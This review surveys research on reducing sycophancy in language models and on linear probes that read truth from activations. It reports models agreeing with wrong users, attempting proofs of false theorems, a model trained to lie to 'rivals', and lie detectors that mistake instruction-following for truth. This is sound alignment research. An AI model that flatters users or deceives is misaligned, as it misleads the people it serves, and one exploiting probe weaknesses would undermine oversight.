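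Using "is" and "is not" equally often in true and false claims would have removed this cue. For example, it is false that "this movie is great" *is* negative sentiment, and true that it *is not* negative sentiment.

Training on data in which users are right half the time also has a drawback, because it teaches a model to give their opinions no weight. A professor of mathematics is usually right about sums, so someone who wanted the most accurate answer would give the professor's view some weight. Ignoring the user's opinion is reasonable if users want an independent check, but it means that the training does not aim only for accuracy.

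### Right and wrong users in the same words

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (April 2026), Pandey balanced the data without wording the claims differently. Each trivia question appears in two prompts, and in both the user says what they believe the answer is and asks whether they are correct. The user's answer is wrong in one prompt and right in the other, and the preferred reply corrects the wrong answer and agrees with the right one.

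A model that always agreed or always disagreed would be right on only half of these examples. The wording around the answer is the same in both prompts, so a model has to use the answer itself. The answer could still contain a cue if wrong answers were easy to recognise without knowing the right one, for example if a question about a city came with the name of a person.

Pandey trained two models on 1,000 such examples with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. A *sham control* used the same prompts and replies but chose the preferred reply at random. Because the random choices carried no information about when to agree, this matched control also accounts for familiarity with the format.

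After training, Mistral-7B's rate of agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% on 50 held-out questions, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 52% to 28%. Pandey used the sham control to interpret a probe of the models' activations, so these figures do not separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of additional training. The figures also cover only users who were wrong. The balanced data should discourage a model from disagreeing too often, but confirming this would require the rate of agreement with users who were right. The test questions had new content but followed the same template as the training questions.

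### False theorems

Filtering limits the training data to claims that a model can already judge, but users also bring claims that are much harder to check. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) studied such claims using problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini used the solution to each problem to write a plausible but false version of the problem. In one case, the original asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40. After an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the false versions, 504 remained.

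An automatic judge, which agreed with human labels 95% of the time, counted a response as sycophantic if it tried to prove the false statement. Unlike Wei and colleagues' prompts, these contain no separate opinion to ignore, because the request itself presents the statement as true. GPT-5 was the least sycophantic of the ten models tested, with a rate of 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most, with 70.2%. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to be less sycophantic, so newer models probably do better.

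To see whether training would help, Petrov and colleagues collected about 15,000 other problems and made false versions of half of them. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, respond to all of them, and kept a response to a false statement only if it disproved the statement and recovered the original theorem. They then fine-tuned the model on a selection of its own responses, 90% of them to false statements and 10% to valid problems.

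The rate of sycophantic responses fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. With 504 problems, the drop is about 1.5 standard errors if the two measurements were independent, so chance could explain some of it. Rejecting every statement would have fitted nine-tenths of the training data, but the model did not start rejecting valid problems, and the share of original problems it solved rose from 33.4% to 37.9%.

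Difficulty probably explains part of the weak result. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B tried to prove the false version of 67.0% of the proof problems it could not solve, compared with 43.8% of those it could. To reject a false theorem on its merits, a model has to find the flaw, and learning to resist the user does not teach it to do that. But the 43.8% rate on solvable problems shows that the model also often failed to use knowledge it had. Having Qwen3-4B repeatedly check and revise its own solution, with no retraining, lowered its overall rate of attempting false proofs to 43.1%. This helped more than fine-tuning, which suggests that many of the failures came from not checking the statement.

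### Wei's method as a baseline

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy reran Wei and colleagues' method on a newer model in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026). They used it as a baseline for testing a reward that needs no correct answers.

Their reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec devised for surveys. For each true-or-false question, the model writes 64 responses to the same prompt, which includes a user's opinion. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The first part of the reward for answer k is

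log (x̄_k / ȳ_k),

where x̄_k is the share of the 64 responses that gave answer k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. An answer therefore earns more when it is more common than the responses predicted. If 60% answer "true" when every response predicted 50%, "true" earns log 1.2, or about 0.18, and "false" earns log 0.8, or about −0.22. The second part of the reward favours accurate predictions.

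Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, an answer that copies the user receives a lower average reward than an honest one. The proof assumes that the responses behave like survey respondents who hold private beliefs and predict the others' answers as well as possible. It does not show that training with this reward will make a model less sycophantic.

To test that, they wrote 1,000 questions with ChatGPT's help and used 800 for training and 100 for the final test. They asked each test question with and without the user's opinion, and defined sycophancy as the share of questions on which the answer changed. The table shows results for SmolLM3-3B, whose sycophancy was between 23% and 27% before training. The standard prompt asks only for an answer, and the other prompt also asks for a prediction. *Pinpoint tuning* adjusts only the attention heads that seem responsible for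 sycophancy. Accuracy was measured on questions that included the user's opinion, and changes in it are given in percentage points.

| Method | Uses correct answers | Sycophancy, standard prompt | Change in accuracy | Sycophancy, prediction prompt | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' method | yes | 1% | +22 | 2% | +22 |
| Pinpoint tuning | yes | 3% | +19 | 19% | −12 |
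| Reward for correct answers | yes | 5% | +17 | 2% | +22 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | no | 4% | +13 | 7% | +20 |

Wei and colleagues' method had the lowest sycophancy under the standard prompt and used about one-eightieth as much compute as the Bayesian Truth Serum. The model was trained only with the standard prompt, so its success with the prediction prompt is evidence of some transfer. Pinpoint tuning did badly when the prompt changed, so the change was a real test.

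The test questions were new, but they came from the same set as the training questions. Mytsyk and colleagues also built a benchmark in which a user pushes back over five turns, but they did not run the baselines on it. The results therefore do not show whether Wei and colleagues' method withstands new kinds of pressure.

When the researchers used only the first part of their reward, the model settled on a single answer. This lowered its sycophancy under the prediction prompt by 24 points and its accuracy by 25. The lower sycophancy score was misleading because counting changed answers tests only invariance, not correctness. The researchers detected the failure from the drop in accuracy.

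The full reward clearly reduced sycophancy on these questions for only two of the five models, although some of the others showed little sycophancy to begin with. For SmolLM3-3B, the second part of the reward alone worked nearly as well as the full reward, which the theory does not explain. The results are encouraging for training without labels, but they give only limited support to this explanation of why it works.

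### Training for the same answer with and without the opinion

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) also avoids using correct answers as training targets. In *consistency training*, the target is whatever the model does when the prompt contains no opinion. The paper compares two versions of this method.

In the version that works on outputs, the model first answers a plain question, such as a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2. The researchers then add a sentence in which the user says they like one of the options, and fine-tune the model to give its earlier response to the new prompt.

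The other version works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads the prompt. It minimises

average over t and l of ‖h_θ(t, l, prompt with opinion) − h_θ₀(t, l, plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation at position t and layer l, θ₀ is the original model and θ is the model during training. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share. This version needs no responses, because it trains the model to process the question as if the opinion were absent.

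A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the prompt with the user's opinion, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at only one layer raised the rate to just 65%.

For training, Irpan and colleagues used questions from three benchmarks. In every question, the user preferred a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a separate benchmark of four-option questions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer. The last column estimates what the score would be if the user's opinion had no effect. A model would still sometimes choose the user's answer by mistake, and the estimate assumes that its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

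| Model | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations | If the opinion had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 97 |

The estimate for Gemma 2 2B is close to the 86% in the copying experiment, which supports the assumption. Both versions of the training reduced the effect of the user's opinion, but for most models only by about a third to a half. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the user's opinion affected least before training, training on activations made almost no difference.

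Accuracy on plain MMLU questions mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Training on the model's own responses seems to have been important for this. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed users' opinions more often. DPO was the best method for Gemma 2 2B, raising avoidance to 72.0%, but it lowered Gemini's avoidance from 86.0% to 73.0%.

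Like data in which users are always wrong, this training data could teach the model to avoid whatever the user likes, because the user's preference counts against an option. If a model answers 66% of the plain questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options, its own answer will match the user's wrong choice only about 11% of the time, compared with 25% if the user had chosen at random.

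The test cannot rule out that the models learned to avoid the user's option, because the users in it are always wrong too. But a model that always avoided that option would score 100%, and the trained models remained well below even the scores expected if the opinion had no effect. They therefore did not follow this rule on every question, though they could have used it on some.

Testing the models with users who are right would show whether they ignore the user's opinion or avoid the user's option, because only avoidance would make them less accurate than they are on questions without an opinion. An easy fix for the training data would be to pick the user's preferred option at random. The preference would then carry no information about the target, and nobody would need to know which options were wrong.

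### Consistent answers can be wrong

Consistency training compares two of a model's answers with each other, and neither has to be true. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia whether the user suggests Sydney, suggests Canberra or offers no opinion. Its answers are consistent, but all of them are wrong. Training it to repeat the answer it gives when the user offers no opinion would even teach it to reject the user's correction.

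A model that gives the same answers whatever the user suggests will be exactly as accurate when users state opinions as when they don't. Consistency training can restore the accuracy a model loses by agreeing with users who are wrong, but it also removes any accuracy the model gains by agreeing with users who are right. It cannot correct errors the model makes when no opinion is stated.

The Bayesian Truth Serum has a similar limit. Mytsyk and colleagues note that their reward favours the answer the model's own knowledge supports, so it would preserve a mistaken belief. Wei and colleagues' method uses correct labels, but its filtering keeps only claims that the model already judges correctly when no opinion is given. In effect, the method trains for consistency on those claims, which avoids reinforcing the model's errors but does not correct them.

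Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the model behaves well on the plain prompt, and they warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much. Opinions and evidence can look alike in a prompt. A model should perhaps not change its answer when a user writes "I think the answer is B", but it often should when the user writes "I measured it, and the result was B". A test of sycophancy training should therefore include cases where the user gives a good reason to change the answer, as well as cases where the user only states a preference.

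### Broader alignment training

Developers face the same problem when they train a model to behave well in general, because success on cases like the training data may not carry over to other cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the model's score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. The test score alone would have overstated the improvement.

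Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas transferred better. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. These results suggest that training data unlike the test can teach a model more than data that closely imitates the test. Similarly, examples with swapped subjects and objects taught BERT something about other sentence constructions.

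This kind of transfer is not yet reliable. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

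## Evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so answers alone cannot always show what training has changed. Min and colleagues faced this problem with BERT, which might have lacked information about word order or had it but not used it. The same question arises for truth. If a model's activations already separate true statements from false ones, training may only need to connect that information to the answer; otherwise, it has to create the information.

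Researchers look for such information with *linear probes*. As a language model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, h, at each word. A linear probe calculates

w · h + b

and answers "true" if the result is positive. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers often fit them by logistic regression. A simpler *mass-mean* probe subtracts the average h of false statements from the average h of true ones.

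The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is chance). A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but ranks false ones above true ones.

Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it can learn a shortcut too. Experiments with probes are therefore also small-scale experiments in counterexample training.

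*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows one way a model trained to predict text can come to represent truth. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so recognising whether a text has been true so far helps the model predict what comes next. The one-layer model first memorised individual facts and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true from false along a line.

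### Affirmative and negated statements

Early truth probes often failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China" and their negations. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, one direction separated true from false affirmative statements, and a roughly perpendicular direction separated true from false negated statements.

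The activations may also encode whether two things are closely associated, as Beijing and China are. Closely associated pairs appear in the true affirmative statements and the false negated ones. The probability of the text follows the same pattern. For LLaMA-2-70B, its correlation with truth was 0.85 on the affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 on the negated ones.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) describe the geometry with two directions. Along a general direction, true statements lie on one side whether or not they contain a negation. Along a *polarity-sensitive* direction, the true and false sides swap when the statement is negated. The table gives an invented example in which statements vary twice as much along the polarity-sensitive direction as along the general one. The last two columns show mass-mean probe scores, where a positive score means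 "true".

| Statement | Correct label | Position (general, polarity-sensitive) | Probe trained on affirmative statements | Probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Berlin is the capital of France. | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France. | true | (1, −2) | −3 (wrong) | 1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | false | (−1, 2) | 3 (wrong) | −1 |

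The affirmative statements alone give the direction (1, 2), which mixes truth with association. With all four statements, each association appears once with each label, so it cancels out and leaves (1, 0). Complete edits remove a shortcut in Joshi and He's linear model in the same way. If both directions varied equally, the probe trained on affirmative statements would give every negated statement a score of zero and do no better than chance.

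Adding negated statements about cities improved Marks and Tegmark's probes mainly on negated statements about Spanish words, so the probes may only have learned to handle "not". But adding "x is smaller than y" to training statements of the form "x is larger than y" also improved accuracy on very different topics. In the two larger models, probes trained on these number comparisons alone scored above 95% on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A cue specific to the wording of the comparisons could hardly have produced that result.

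Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were improbable, so the models encode something about truth beyond how likely the text is. However, the statements were all simple and uncontroversial, and the experiment cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in models from both the LLaMA and Gemma families. Their probe, which models polarity explicitly, classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. In more realistic scenarios, it correctly classified 95% of lies and honest answers, compared with 79% for logistic regression. They acknowledge that the general direction may be a combination of other features, since they could test only some kinds of change in the data.

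### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can fail on new text because it learned the wrong direction or because the model no longer separates true from false there. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to isolate the second cause by training a new probe on every altered version of their data. They altered statements in five ways:

- adding one to five typing errors
- inserting stray punctuation
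- negating the statement and reversing its label
- changing the word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- translating the statement into French or Spanish.

They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity,

exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier words)],

where N is the number of words or word pieces and uᵢ is the i-th of them. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text hard to predict.

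With the original wording of one simple dataset, probes of Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. The scores fell as perplexity rose on all four datasets tested. The fall was just as steep on questions the model had answered correctly in a standard benchmark, so a correct answer to a familiar wording did not mean that the probes would still separate true statements from false ones when the form changed.

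Negation was an exception. It hardly affected the newly trained probes, which suggests that the earlier failures on "not" came from the probes' training data and not from the model. Translation, by contrast, reduced the separation considerably without noticeably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured here cannot be the whole explanation.

The decline also varied greatly between models. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest, had the steepest slope on every dataset, while all four slopes for Gemma-3-4B were within their margins of error of zero. Some alterations may also have removed information instead of just rewording it, since a typo in a name can make it unclear which person or place the statement is about. Haller and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases because they considered them hard to generate reliably. Their results are good evidence that the separation depends on the form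 of the text in many models, but they don't show how much it would weaken under ordinary rewording.

### Different kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied what the statements were about and why a model might say something false. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

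These probes did little better than chance on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test this, the researchers first recorded the model's answers to science questions. They then added a user who had relevant expertise and stated an opinion, and compared cases where the model switched to the user's opinion with cases where it kept its original answer.

The probes also scored about 0.55 on statements that followed a request to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers count the true statements here as lies because they break the user's expectation. A probe that ranked these statements perfectly by factual truth would therefore score 0, so a score of 0.55 does not mean the probes detected nothing.

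A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist but narrow training data does not identify them. They propose that the model also has specialised truth directions. This fits the geometry of negation, where a narrow training set also gives a mixture of directions.

However, the joint result does not prove that the different kinds of data share one feature, because a linear probe can do well on all of them by adding up a separate cue for each. Good performance on a kind of lie left out of training would be better evidence, but probes trained on a single kind of truth transferred poorly to sycophancy. A probe that also succeeds when true statements count as lies cannot be measuring factual truth alone.

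Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer from

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the directions of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer. But the expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. When w_B already classifies that data almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a substitute for the labels, so a close relationship is to be expected.

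Post-training seems to have made the models represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) describes an extreme form of the problem. In a simple game, the prompt contains a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

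| | Ally, value 1 | Ally, value 0 | Rival, value 1 | Rival, value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore represent either, and its training data cannot show which. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The same problem occurs in the invented negation example, where the intended rule and the new shortcut both fit every training sentence.

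With rivals, the true value and the prescribed answer are opposite labels, so a probe's AUROC scores for them add up to exactly 1. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At its final layer, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for the true value and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 for the true value, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

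The mixed training set had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain. But the model clearly still encoded the true value. A linear probe could not have computed it from the prescribed answer and the listener's role alone, because the same answer implies opposite values for allies and rivals.

The aliasing doesn't always mislead. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the true value was, and probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on conversations with rivals. Which of the two readings a probe learns can also depend on small details. On rival trials using one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on that version scored 0.080, while a probe trained on another version scored 0.986. Both were perfect on allies, so testing on more conversations with allies would not have distinguished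 them.

The prompt in this game states the secret value, so a probe could be detecting a stored copy of it. The experiment shows that a low score is weak evidence that a model no longer represents the truth, but we can infer little from it about how models represent facts they have to recall.

### Lie detectors and their training data

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight earlier probes that differ mainly in their training data. They had three language models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it agreed with the character's beliefs.

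In the original data, every true reply follows the ordinary assistant's prompt and every false reply follows a character's prompt, so a probe could classify them by the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both true and false replies after the character's prompt.

They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it. In the *likelihood* test, earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable. In the *compliance* test, only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. For example, the model is told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

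| Training data | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
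| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| New probe: chat replies and forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes scored well when each reply had its own prompt, but two of those in the table fell below chance when the replies shared a prompt. In the compliance test, scores near 0 suggest that the probes had mostly learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions. Including negated statements did not prevent this, because a true statement is also the compliant reply when a user asks for a fact.

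The new probe's training data adds questions paired with a system prompt instruction to give the wrong answer. The true answer violates the instruction, and the model assigns it a very low probability, so these examples are counterexamples to using either compliance or likelihood as a cue for truth. The probe in the second row is close to a matched control because its data has the same statement formats without the forced answers, although it also covers one fewer topic.

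The researchers acknowledge that the perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because they designed the data to remove that cue. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on characters is better evidence, since the training data contains no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. But the true replies in that test are also unlikely and disobedient, so the test still resembles the forced answers in the ways that matter most.

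Other cues probably remain. In Gemma-4-31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the tests for likelihood and compliance, and on a third test in which a character privately holds a false belief. But it scored 0.171 when both replies followed the same character's prompt, so passing tests for three known cues had not made it a reliable truth detector.

### Honest agreement as a counterexample

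A probe for sycophancy could take a shortcut and just detect agreement. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tried to prevent this with counterexamples in which the user is right and the assistant honestly agrees. These made up 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples. In the rest, the assistant corrected the user.

Their best probe of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 on new examples of the same kind and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not in its training data. But a probe that detected only agreement would also score well. It would correctly rank a sycophantic reply above every correction and tie with every honest agreement, for an AUROC of

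0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855.

If the arithmetic data contains a similar share of honest agreements, 0.879 is barely better than this shortcut would score. The 0.976 on familiar topics is harder to explain by the shortcut. Directly comparing sycophantic with honest agreements would settle the question, but Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not do this.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, avoid the problem by having the assistant agree in every example, so the probe cannot use agreement to predict the label. The label depends only on whether the user's claim is true, and each pair of examples differs only in the part that makes the claim true or false. The drawback is that the probe can succeed by recognising false claims, without detecting anything about the assistant's decision to agree.

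They used the same claims to train probes for truth alone. With a million labels, the AUROC rose from 0.82 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.944 in the largest. The largest model needed about 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, compared with 8,200 for the smallest. Truth seems easier to extract from larger models, much as models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples in the grammar experiments.

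### Before and after training

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a probe could extract known shortcuts from the representations of models trained to avoid them. The more strongly a method pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the easier the shortcuts were to extract. If training had removed the shortcuts from the representations, they should have become harder to extract.

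*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same pattern for cues such as negation and word overlap, on two inference datasets and FEVER. Every debiasing method tested except the paper's own made several of the cues easier to extract.

The debiasing may still have worked, because a model may have to detect a cue to correct for it. In Jha and colleagues' number sequences, a network could learn to check the pattern only when a 2 was present, which requires detecting the 2. Many of the debiasing methods also change the training objective, so the results may not carry over to counterexample data. They do show that a model's answers can improve while the old cue stays fully available.

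Pandey compared probes before and after anti-sycophancy training on balanced preference data. Probes that distinguish users who are wrong from users who are right also distinguished ordinary false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, the smallest. After training, the two models tested agreed with wrong users far less often, but the AUROC for this transfer changed by less than 0.026, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance for equivalence. In the sham controls, it changed by less than 0.002.

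The training therefore seems to have changed how the models used the information more than whether they had it. The same may be true of Meta's update of Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, after which sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%. Before the update, 57 of the 72 *attention heads* (components that move information between words) most involved in sycophancy were also among the 72 most involved in recognising false statements, compared with 51 afterwards.

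These transfer scores are much higher than the 0.55 that Ying and colleagues found for sycophancy. Pandey attributes the difference to comparing broader sets of directions. The two studies also measure different things. Pandey's probes read the activations before the model replies and contrast wrong users with right ones, so they detect whether the user's claim is false. Ying and colleagues contrast replies in which the model did and didn't give in to the user. A model could represent the falsity of a user's claim in the same way as ordinary truth, but represent giving in differently.

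### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and had the model label each statement as true or false. In the table for LLaMA-2-13B, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it does real true statements, or the reverse. All the directions come from mass-mean probes.

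| Training statements | Effect on false statements | Effect on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Adding negated statements about cities to the probes' training data strengthened the effect. Adding "smaller than" statements weakened the effect, even though it had made the probes more accurate, and in LLaMA-2-70B it made almost no difference. A more accurate probe is therefore not necessarily closer to what the model uses. The direction for likely text also had a considerable effect, probably because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always more probable than false ones, so a direction can change the model's answer without representing truth.

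Later experiments found similar gaps. Ying and colleagues made Llama more confident in correct answers by moving its activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, but moving them along a general truth direction slightly lowered its performance. Bajwa and Poesio moved activations along a direction for deception, which often changed the model's judgement of whether a reply was deceptive but hardly made its own replies to new scenarios more deceptive.

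Pandey's interventions come closer to showing how sycophancy works. Silencing the shared attention heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging separate statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after). These heads evidently make the model less likely to agree with wrong users, but other components must be able to support its factual judgements.

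The effects of removing a single direction are harder to interpret. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement with wrong users by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, so the updated model seems to depend more on that direction. In the two models that Pandey trained against sycophancy, removing the direction for false statements lowered sycophancy. The interventions show that these directions affect the answer, but they don't show that anti-sycophancy training taught the models to base their answers on truth.
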